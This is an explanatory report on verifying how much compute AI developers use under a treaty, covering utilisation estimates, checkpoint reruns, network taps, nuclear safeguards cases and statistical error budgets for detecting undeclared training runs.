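Pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, typically reaches an MFU of 20 to 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. That range comes from research published in 2022, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still gives a steady MFU of only 21% on Nvidia's B300 chips, even after the developers had optimised the training. The average over the run was 18%, because the chips took time to return to their steady speed after restarts. An inspector who assumed 50% would calculate that the run needed only 36% of the chip-hours it used.

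Reinforcement learning is less predictable. When chips generate answers in batches, short answers finish early and leave part of the hardware underused until the longest one is complete. *TIDE* (2026) found that idle and inefficient time wasted 17 to 40% of the chip-hours in each training step, in tests on database queries and mathematics problems. In one *JigsawRL* test, the chips spent more than half of their answer-generation time working on very small batches.

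The *TIDE* percentages compare real training with the best possible schedule on the same chips, so an inspector cannot use them as values for MFU. Even the best schedule may leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. *CTRL* (2026) explains that chips generating an answer must reread the model's parameters from memory at every step, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

The factor of six is also wrong for reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, scoring it takes two more and training on it takes six. A token that goes through all three stages takes about ten, while a token in a discarded answer may take only two. The developer would have to declare how many tokens went through each stage.

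Inference has the same memory bottleneck when it generates text. Baker and colleagues give a range for AI chips in general of below 1% to around 90%, which is too wide to use in a balance. Chips can also appear fully busy while their MFU is low, because the usual activity monitors detect that a program is running but don't measure how much arithmetic it does. Method B is easier to apply to inference in one respect, since the chips don't normally repeat operations. But power is a poor guide to the number of operations when memory limits the work.

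An inspector would therefore need a separate utilisation figure for each type of declared work. These figures may be difficult to obtain if a developer runs several types on the same chip. The *CTRL* system, for example, trains a model and generates answers at the same time on shared chips. Erben and colleagues note that current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for programs that share a chip.

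### Rerunning samples of the declared work

To verify a declared training run, an inspector can repeat parts of it. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. The inspector picks random pairs of consecutive checkpoints, restarts training from the earlier checkpoint in each pair and checks whether it leads to the later one. For inference, the inspector can rerun a random sample of users' requests. Some scientific simulations also save checkpoints that an inspector could test in the same way.

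A successful rerun shows that the declared code and data produce the declared result, but it doesn't prove that the whole run took place as described. A developer might join parts of different runs. The records would then be wrong only at the joins, which a random sample would probably miss. Baker and colleagues draw on a proposal by Choi and colleagues to apply tests that need little compute to every part of a run. One test checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used to train it.

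Choi and colleagues would also require developers to start from random parameter values and put the training data in a random order, which makes records harder to forge. Experiments support these defences, but testing has been limited. A random order is impossible when the model generates its own training data during the run, as it often does in reinforcement learning.

Reruns could also help with the utilisation problem. If the inspector times the declared code on the same type of chip, they can estimate how long the full run should have taken. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might need to submit two versions of the code, one arranged for easy checking and one that runs at the original speed. The inspector would still need to check that the second version wasn't padded with unnecessary work. Timing only a few servers might also overestimate the full run's MFU, because communication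 can slow down a large cluster.

### Recording network traffic

Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes catching the undeclared jobs that reruns miss by recording all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The operator would then have to explain any part of the record that an inspector chose.

Inspectors would place network taps, devices that copy traffic, on the cables connecting the servers to the outside. Each tap would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data but do not reveal its contents. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. The operator would keep the data and a list of what each part represents, such as the answer to a particular request.

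Later, the inspector selects some hashes at random, and the operator supplies the data behind them to a sealed group of computers inside the data centre. These computers check that the data produces the recorded hashes, then rerun the work and compare the results. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the operator fails the check. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties investigate.

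The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chip inventories. If 1,000 randomly chosen records all pass the check, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of the records are false. At the example site, 0.3% of 190 million chip-hours is about 570,000. At an MFU of 50%, that would be enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. This estimate assumes that each record covers the same amount of computing and that every job leaves a record.

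An operator could break the second assumption by sending data past the taps, for example through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya would use shielding, filters and jamming to limit this leakage to less than a few kilobits per second. Inspectors could also test whether supposedly empty servers are empty by filling their memory with random data and asking for pieces of it at short notice. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if the test covered their disks too.

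The design suits inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can handle inference without exchanging much data with the rest of the site, so the taps have relatively little to record. In a large training run, thousands of chips communicate constantly, so inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap its much faster internal network. Baker and colleagues calculate that all the traffic from a single tap on such a network could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds.

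Network records would also not show how many chip-hours a job needed. To estimate this, Cankaya proposes resource accounting. The inspector would simulate how the declared work would have used the chips' memory and processors, then compare the simulation with the number of tokens or training updates the site produced. Exact reruns could improve the simulation, because tiny rounding errors in the results reveal how the software divided up the work. Resource accounting could replace the assumed MFU with an estimate for each job, but the draft only sketches the idea and refers to unpublished research by others.

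Cankaya expects that verifying only a model's total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to prevent secret AI development. The draft's aim is therefore to identify every use of a model. This would support many more rules than a chip-hour balance could, such as a ban on using approved models for cyberattacks, but it requires much more equipment and access.

### What exists and how it protects secrets

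Nobody has built the complete system, although several of its parts exist.

| Part | Current state |
|---|---|
| Network taps and recorders | In commercial use; the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange installed 60 devices |
| Taps that two rival states can both trust | A published design that still needs engineering tests and attempts to break it |
| Filters that remove hidden messages from network traffic | A working research device, but not the simpler, fixed-function version that a treaty would probably need |
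| Exact reruns of inference | A proof of concept on a small language model, not yet optimised for speed |
| Sealed computers for audits | Similar systems exist for inspecting nuclear warheads, but not for AI |
| Resource accounting | A proposal |

Much of the design protects the operator's secrets, because the operator worries about theft of its models as well as false accusations. The operator's confidential data never leaves the building. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the taps send to the inspector, and the operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that they contain no other data. The operator's equipment then retransmits the signal at altered times, so a tap cannot leak information through small changes in timing.

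The sealed group would contain at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The group would release a result only if all the sets agreed, and by default the result would include little more than whether the records passed. A malicious computer could still leak one bit of information by causing a disagreement, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

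Zero-knowledge proofs could make the sealed computers unnecessary, because they let the operator prove mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The chip could process those tokens in a fraction of a second. Proofs this slow could be used for small samples, but not for a whole quarter's work.

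Counting operations on the chips would avoid having to estimate utilisation. In *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding a separate processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-evident case. It would monitor the chip's work and could add up the FLOP in a training run across many chips without revealing the model. They aimed for a version that could be ready by 2027, possibly by adding parts to existing chips, but they published a design and a research plan, not a working device. Building the processor into new chips would be more secure, but they estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development, or until between 2030 and 2034 if chipmakers began work at the end of 2026.

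## What a mismatch would and would not reveal

Until chips can securely count their own operations, inspectors will have to compare imperfect estimates, and some of these will not match even when a site's operator has reported honestly. Inspectors can use a mismatch to decide what to measure next.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Violation | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments exceed inventory | Chips are in transit, or the owner scrapped or resold them without recording it | The owner moved chips to a hidden site | Trace the missing serial numbers from their last recorded holder |
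| Power exceeds what the declared chips explain | Inefficient cooling, or many ordinary servers | Undeclared chips in the building | Meter the cooling separately and inspect the server rooms |
| Active chip-hours exceed declared work | Failed experiments, slow software or repeated operations | An undeclared training run | Time a rerun of the declared code on the same chips |
| Declared work exceeds what the chip-hours allow | The run began in an earlier period, used 8-bit numbers or took place partly at another declared site | Part of the run took place at a hidden site, or never took place | Check the dates and number format, then time a rerun |
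| A model performs better than its declared compute predicts | Better algorithms or data, or training on a public model's output | A larger run than declared, or an undeclared model that supplied the training data | Trace a sample of the training data and rerun part of the training |

Active chip-hours will probably exceed declared work at most sites, because nearly every inefficiency increases the chip-hours needed for a given amount of work. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ because some operations are repeated. Baker and colleagues add that some operators deliberately accept lower throughput to give users faster answers. Inefficiency cannot explain the opposite mismatch, in which a developer declares more work than the chips had time to do.

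### More work than the chips could do

Suppose inspectors measure 108 million active chip-hours at the example site, half the number available in the quarter. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those chip-hours. The developer declares a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies an MFU of 80%, well above the usual 20 to 60% for pre-training.

The dates are easiest to check. If the run began in the previous quarter, some of the work belongs in that quarter's accounts. The inspector can then look at the number format in the code. Using 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's peak speed, so if the run used them, its MFU would have been only 40%, which is ordinary. Timing a rerun would confirm this.

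If the code uses 16-bit numbers and the rerun also reaches 40%, the declared run must have needed 216 million chip-hours. The other 108 million, equal to 50,000 chips working all quarter, must have come from elsewhere. The gap could still be a reporting error. The developer may have split the run between two declared sites and reported all of it at one. The second site should then have about 108 million active chip-hours beyond those used for its declared work. If no site has such a surplus, the developer either used an undeclared cluster or declared work that never took place, perhaps to disguise another use of the chips.

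A developer with a secret cluster may have a reason to overstate the work done at a declared site. Once a model is on sale, its developer has to explain where it came from, and the easiest explanation may be to attribute the whole run to that site.

This mismatch can also give the inspector a firmer result than the others, because utilisation can be low for many reasons but cannot exceed 100%. If the developer had declared 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of 16-bit work, the calculated utilisation would have exceeded 100%, so the declaration or the chip-hour measurement would have to be wrong.

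### Inferring compute from performance

An inspector can also work backwards from a finished model. Models trained with more compute generally score higher on tests, so a surprisingly good score could point to a larger run than the developer declared. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied this relationship in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is

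ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and the left-hand side is the log-odds. The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field, the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, and the model effect captures everything else.

If a developer declares 10²⁵ FLOP for a model, its earlier models might suggest a score of 50% at that compute. If the model scores 70%, its log-odds are 0.85 instead of zero. Dividing 0.85 by 0.79, the increase in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, gives about 1.07. The score corresponds to 10^1.07, or about 12, times the declared compute.

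That result looks suspicious but could still come from an honest declaration, because efficiency varies widely even after the equation accounts for the developer and the release period. Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. If this variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 4% of honestly declared models would perform as if they had used at least 12 times their declared compute. Smaller violations would be indistinguishable from this variation, since secretly doubling the compute would raise the expected score only from 50% to 56%.

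The inspector also needs a reliable baseline for the expected score, which varies over time and between companies. Models released from mid-2024 to early 2025 needed 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score than those released in late 2022 and most of 2023. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers, but DeepSeek only 2.3 times more efficiently. On a mathematics test, the variation between individual models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, possibly because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

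Some of this variation may come from errors in the compute figures, since several leading developers do not publish the size of their models or training data. If so, better records would make the inference more precise. The figures end in March 2025, so an inspector would have to refit the equation for current models.

Performance is more informative when the mismatch is very large. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, and the compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold during the period they studied. If a developer claimed to have matched the world's best model with a thousandth of its compute, an inspector would have good reason to ask how. Such a claim could be true for a lower score. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. It fell nearly 8,000-fold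 when the researchers included small developers, though they mention that result only in passing.

Distillation can produce a large mismatch without any false figures. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write 2 trillion tokens of text and trains a model with 10 billion parameters on them. The computation breaks down as follows:

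| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Train the student | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Generate its training text | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Train the teacher, which Meta has already done | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The student's training is well below the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, yet it benefits from a run more than 300 times larger. An inspector who counted only the student's training would find that the model performed far better than that training could explain. This is innocent if the teacher is a public model such as Llama, but it is a sign of an undeclared run if the teacher is the developer's own secret model.

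Other synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model has generated, causes the same difficulty. Much of the computation may go into generating, testing and selecting the material rather than training on it. Erben and colleagues cite this as one reason the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They also cite models that perform better by computing for longer when they answer a question, which does not add to their training compute.

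An inspector could investigate a mismatch by asking where the training data came from. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer take a random sample of the data and show its position in a public dataset, name the third party that supplied it, or produce the program that generated it. They warn that the supplier might be working with the developer, and that the inspector might also have to audit the program.

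### What nuclear discrepancies turned out to be

A plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan, which started up in 1988, had one of the largest known gaps in its accounts. Its operator soon noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities. The operator could measure the trapped powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15%. Lyman writes that even if all 69 kg was in the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had diverted a significant quantity.

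The agency wanted the operator to cut open the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and measure the powder directly. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, recovered the powder and replaced old equipment at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium had been in the plant, though the remaining discrepancy could still have exceeded one significant quantity.

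An operator can also explain a gap with estimates that are hard to check. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that a separate reprocessing plant at Tokai had received 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the shippers' estimates implied. A few months later it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to discarded fuel casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questioned how the operator could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in such waste is hard to measure.

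The plutonium missing at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant had leaked onto the floor from a broken pipe, which led to one of the tanks where the operator measured incoming material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* gives metal fatigue as the most likely cause, because the suspended tank swayed when its contents were stirred. Over at least eight months, 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel leaked out. According to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, it contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities.

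The accounts gave the first useful warning in March 2005, when the plant's safeguards staff noticed an unusual shipper/receiver difference. A camera inspection on 20 April found the leak. Staff could have found it sooner, and the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) criticises operators for failing to monitor the plant's process indicators. Lyman notes that the operator and European inspectors had described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as "fully operational" in 2001.

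Nobody had diverted the plutonium; the liquid had collected in a shielded, steel-lined concrete cell, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. The British safety regulator prosecuted the operator, which had to pay a £500,000 fine and more than £67,000 in costs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the regulator's investigation produced 55 recommendations and actions.

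North Korea's discrepancy was more suspicious, although the amount may have been smaller. On 4 May 1992, it declared that it had separated about 100 g of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. It could show inspectors this plutonium, so weighing it would not have exposed an undeclared stock. But by July, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspection results had begun to contradict the declared history.

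Albright (1994) explains in *North Korean Plutonium Production* how samples from the plant revealed the contradiction. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates how long ago someone purified the plutonium. Swipes from inside the glove boxes pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different share of plutonium-240 than the declared product, which suggested that the two came from different fuel.

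North Korea replied that waste from a small separation in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how it had run the reactor could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements. Even those measurements could not establish how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. The amount was at most a few tens of grams if the plutonium came from a small research reactor, but it could have been several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor at the same complex.

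American satellite images showed two camouflaged sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Inspecting them might have settled the question, but North Korea refused the IAEA's request, calling them military sites. On 1 April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance. The IAEA based that finding on the refusal of access, and reported only that it could not verify that no diversion had taken place.

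The next year North Korea unloaded the larger reactor so quickly that inspectors could not select the fuel rods that would have shown how long the fuel had been inside. An AI operator could similarly destroy evidence by overwriting logs and checkpoints. In October 1994 an agreement with the United States froze the programme but put off access to the suspected waste sites for at least five years (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). In 2005, thirteen years after the declaration, the Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* still gave only a worst-case estimate of about 10 kg of plutonium.

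The size of these gaps was a poor guide to their cause. The 160 kg gap at THORP came from an accident, and most of the 69 kg at Tokai was stuck in the equipment, while the probable violation, in North Korea, involved perhaps 10 kg and possibly much less. A mismatch gave inspectors a reason to open a glove box, send in a camera or ask for a site visit. Evidence of intent had to come from other sources, such as the camouflage on the North Korean waste sites.

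### When the records agree

North Korea's declaration also shows why a match can mislead. The plutonium North Korea presented was consistent with the amount it had declared, but it controlled both. Laboratories outside its control, in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and the United States, analysed the samples.

Krawec describes how the IAEA compares information from the state, from its own inspections, and from other sources such as news reports and other governments. Inspectors of AI would need similarly varied sources. At a data centre owned by an AI developer, one company could supply the chip list, electricity readings, chip-hour logs and training records, and could make them agree by generating all four from the same spreadsheet.

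Suppose an inspector has a 30% chance of detecting a false entry in any one record. If a developer has to falsify three independent records, the chance that the inspector misses all three is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the chance of detection rises to about 66%. If all three records come from the same database and contain the same false figure, checking all three leaves the chance of detection near 30%.

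Cloud companies could provide one independent source. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask them what type of work a customer ran and how much computing it used, since the companies already collect much of this information for billing and monitoring. This would help less if the cloud company and the developer were closely integrated or part of the same business. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies, and an EU regulator might have trouble obtaining the records because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

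Grid operators and chipmakers would have records that the developer did not write. But in a dispute between states, a government might be able to influence all of these companies. The inspector's own meters and chip counts would then be better evidence than more company records.

### Responding to an ambiguous finding

Sometimes the next measurement will not resolve the mismatch, or the declaring party will not allow that measurement. Baker and colleagues list five increasingly forceful responses. They say little about the drawbacks of asking for clarification or imposing partial penalties, but the nuclear cases give some idea of them.

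| Response | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The inspector asks for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts | Little money, but a violation could continue in the meantime |
| Focused investigation | The inspector samples more chips and jobs, or interviews more staff, in the suspicious area | More staff and computing than inspectors could afford to use everywhere |
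| More intrusive checks | The inspector receives more detailed test results or, in the end, reads the code | Possible leaks of commercial or military secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The operator switches off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation | Lost computing, whether or not there was a violation |
| Partial penalties | The enforcing states impose a reduced penalty, or a full one with some probability | An honest party may pay for a mistake, and a penalty may end its cooperation |

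The Tokai clean-out was a focused investigation that cost the operator $100 million, even though most of its powder was where the operator had declared it to be. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in such costs, because they give declaring parties a reason to keep careful records. For chips, a focused investigation could be as simple as recounting every chip in one building, which should be much cheaper than dismantling glove boxes.

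More intrusive checks require deciding how much information may leave the site. A compliance test would normally return only a yes or no. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm or a small amount of training data, although a large model's weights are far larger. They suggest first showing the declarations to the developer's own staff, who may already know the contents and could report anything false.

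A pause can stop a suspected training run before the model is finished, which none of the milder responses can guarantee. But at $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off the whole example site would cost about $4.8 million a day in lost computing. If the investigation took two years, as the clean-out at Tokai did, the total would be about $3.5 billion. A pause also covers only declared clusters, so it would not stop a run at a hidden site.

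Partial penalties are meant to deter a state from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one, but even a mild penalty can backfire. In June 1994 the IAEA's board suspended technical aid to North Korea worth about $250,000 a year, and Fischer records that North Korea gave notice three days later that it was leaving the agency. It remained bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors could keep watching the fuel it had unloaded.

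An agreement could also make refusing to cooperate itself a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If a state blocked access to a data centre, inspectors could then report it without first having to prove what the chips there had been used for.

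## How much error the accounts could tolerate

Inspectors can't investigate every unexplained chip-hour, so they need to know how large a discrepancy matters. Nuclear inspectors use a threshold called the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. AI has no agreed equivalent, but existing laws and proposals contain several numbers that could serve as one.

### Candidates for a significant quantity

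The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing it is legal but brings extra duties. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, because the current one would cover older models that probably don't pose systemic risk. They think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so the right threshold depends partly on how many models regulators have the staff to examine.

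Scher and colleagues set much lower limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those from 10²² FLOP. They acknowledge that nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they chose low limits because setting them too high could be disastrous. Two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. With 2025 methods, a secret run just over 10²⁴ FLOP would probably have produced a weaker model than either.

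Baker and colleagues want to oversee the use of "thousands of AI chips for multiple months" without intruding on smaller projects, but they don't give a number of operations. At an MFU of 40%, 2,000 chips like those at the example site would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, and 9,000 would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ in six. A case near the lower end, 3,000 chips for 90 days, comes to 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the EU threshold.

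None of the AI numbers has the kind of physical basis that the IAEA's 8 kg has, so negotiators would have to choose a number partly by judgement.

The tolerable error would also depend on what inspectors can find outside the declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the size of run at which a policy stops being effective. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a summary of their work, puts this point at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for the detection of hidden capacity, or more if the owner actively conceals the chips. In 90 days at an MFU of 40%, that many chips would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A state that could get 10,000 chips past the chip accounts would have little reason to hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at a declared site. Very precise balances would therefore be worth their cost only if inspectors were also good at finding hidden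 sites.

### Why the amount keeps falling

The amount of computation that matters falls as better algorithms and data reduce how much is needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting some research on AI algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

The 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given test score fell 7.5-fold between two groups of models released, on average, a little over a year and a half apart, which is roughly 3.5-fold a year. If that rate continued, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in less than two years. For a low score, the study found a 50-fold fall in about two years. At that rate, the tenfold fall would take about 14 months. Both figures come from models released by March 2025, so the current rate could be different.

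Other considerations could push a legal threshold upwards. Erben and colleagues note that society may learn to cope with a capability that was once risky, and that regulators can assess only so many models. They suggest reviewing the EU threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run. The computation used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024, so a threshold tied to the largest run would have risen at about that rate, while one tied to a fixed capability would have fallen. If the first rose 4.5-fold a year and the second fell 3.5-fold, starting from the same level, they would differ by a factor of about 16 after a year.

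The rising line suits a regulator who wants to examine the leading models, but a treaty meant to cap everyone's capability would have to use the falling line, so its inspectors would have to keep making their balances more precise.

### The tolerance at the example site

At an MFU of 40%, one chip-hour at the example site yields 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.40 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of the 216 million available in 90 days. For a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms, the run must be at least 3.29 sigma, so sigma can be at most 3.2% ÷ 3.29, or about 1% of the site's chip-hours.

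The table applies the same calculation to the other candidates. These figures and the error budget that follows are original calculations for a hypothetical site, not published estimates.

| Run to be detected | Chip-hours at 40% MFU | Share of the site's quarter | Largest tolerable sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins in MIRI's draft) | 6,900 | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban in MIRI's draft) | 690,000 | 0.32% | 0.1% |
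| 3,000 chips for 90 days (one reading of Baker and colleagues) | 6.5 million | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU line) | 6.9 million | 3.2% | 1% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (Erben and colleagues' proposal) | 69 million | 32% | 10% |

With a sigma of 10%, the inspector could reliably detect only diversions of about 10²⁶ FLOP or more, a third of what the site could do in the quarter. Detecting a diversion of 10²² FLOP would require a sigma of about 2,100 chip-hours, roughly what one chip could supply in the quarter. No balance for 100,000 chips is likely to be that precise, so the inspector would need other methods to verify compliance with MIRI's lower limit.

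A large nuclear plant has the same difficulty. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a plant that processes 100 significant quantities a year with a measurement error of 0.5%. Its sigma is half a significant quantity, too large to detect the loss of one. In general, the tolerable sigma, as a share of throughput, is about 30% divided by the number of significant quantities processed in one period. The example site could complete 31 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter, so its tolerable sigma is about 1%. Rokkasho, with about 935 significant quantities a year, would need 0.03%.

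The assumed MFU of 40% may make detection look easier than it would be. An undeclared run that reached 50% would take only 5.6 million chip-hours. A run that used 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's peak speed, would take 3.5 million at 40% MFU, and sigma would have to be 0.5% to detect it.

Inspectors could tolerate more error if they accepted a lower chance of detection. For a 50% chance, the run need only equal 1.645 sigma, so a sigma of 2% would be small enough. A 50% chance might be acceptable alongside other sources of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. If the other layers together also had a 50% chance of exposing the run, the combined chance would be 75%.

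### An error budget

We can check whether a sigma of 1% is realistic by considering a quarter in which the example site's operator reported honestly. The chips were active for 190 million chip-hours, and the declared work needed all of those hours, so any gap in the balance comes from error alone.

The first version of the budget uses one meter for the whole site and general figures for everything else. In the second, the inspector meters every server and times reruns of the declared code. All errors are in millions of chip-hours.

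| Source of error | Site meter, general figures | Error | Server meters, timed reruns | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 0.1% of entries wrong (assumed) | At most 0.2 | The same | At most 0.2 |
| Electricity meter | 0.1%, as for Kocher and colleagues' laboratory meter | 0.3 | Needs only to show whether a server is busy | Near 0 |
| Cooling and losses | PUE uncertain by 0.01 (assumed) | 2.8 | Not included in the readings | 0 |
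| Networking, storage and other computers | Uncertain by 5% (assumed) | 3.5 | Not included in the readings | 0 |
| Recognising active chip-hours | Power of an active server uncertain by 5%, as in Newkirk and colleagues' tests | 12.4 | 0.5% of active hours misjudged (assumed) | 0.9 |
| Utilisation | MFU anywhere from 20 to 60%, the usual range for pre-training | 55 | Training speed uncertain by 1.5% | 2.8 |
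| **Sigma** | | **57 (26% of the site)** | | **3.0 (1.4%)** |
| **Smallest run reliably detected** | | **2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP** | | **1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP** |

Sigma is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which assumes the errors are independent. Squaring gives the largest error much more weight than the rest. The utilisation error accounts for about 95% of the total variance in the first version and 90% in the second, so a perfect electricity meter would barely reduce sigma in either.

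Narrowing the range for utilisation would help a great deal at first. If the inspector knew that MFU lay between 38 and 43%, the range Meta reported for Llama 3.1, the utilisation error would fall from 55 million chip-hours to about 7 million. The largest error would then come from the power drawn by an active server, at 12.4 million chip-hours, and sigma would be about 15 million, or 7% of the site's chip-hours. Moving the meters closer to the chips would then make sense.

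Even the second version is slightly too imprecise to meet the 1% needed for 10²⁵ FLOP, and it is about 14 times too imprecise for 10²⁴. It is also optimistic. The 1.5% comes from the 1 to 2% by which Meta's training speed varied with the time of day. Reruns at different hours would average out part of that variation but would not capture restarts or slow communication across the full cluster. The figure also applies only to pre-training. Reinforcement learning and inference are less predictable. Earlier research found that honest estimates of a run's size could differ by a factor of two, which would exceed every other error in the table.

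The inspector also has to estimate sigma. In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues consider an inspector with records from three earlier inspections, each with ten pairs of operator and inspector measurements. If that inspector sets the alarm threshold at 1.65 times the estimated sigma, there is only a 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate is 5% or less. To raise that chance to 99%, the inspector must set the threshold at 2.94 times the estimate when random and systematic errors are equally large.

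A new AI inspectorate would start with similarly short records. With the alarm threshold at 2.94 sigma, a run would have to be about 4.6 sigma to have a 95% chance of detection, and the error the example site could tolerate would fall from 1% to 0.7%. More inspections would make the estimate of sigma more reliable and allow a lower threshold.

### Errors across twenty sites

A state may have many data centres, and their errors can add up in two very different ways. Bonner and colleagues give the variance of a sum of n equal measurements as

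variance = n² × (systematic error)² + n × (random error)²

If the errors at n sites are random, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of n, because overestimates at some sites partly cancel underestimates at others. A systematic error common to all the sites doesn't cancel, so the resulting error in the total grows in direct proportion to n. The table applies this to 20 copies of the example site, each with an error of 2%.

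| | One site | 20 sites, independent errors | 20 sites, shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma in chip-hours | 4.3 million | 19 million | 86 million |
| Sigma as a share of the total | 2% | 0.45% | 2% |
| Smallest diversion reliably detected | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A badly fitted meter at one site would be an independent error, but if inspectors used the same wrong MFU or H100 power figure at every site, the bias would be shared. Most of the error budget comes from shared figures like these, so the balance for a whole country could easily be closer to the last column. Inspectors could reduce the shared error by calibrating their figures on several unrelated clusters.

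Even in the favourable case, the smallest diversion that inspectors could reliably detect grows from 2.0 × 10²⁵ to 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The percentage error is smaller, but it applies to 20 times as many chip-hours.

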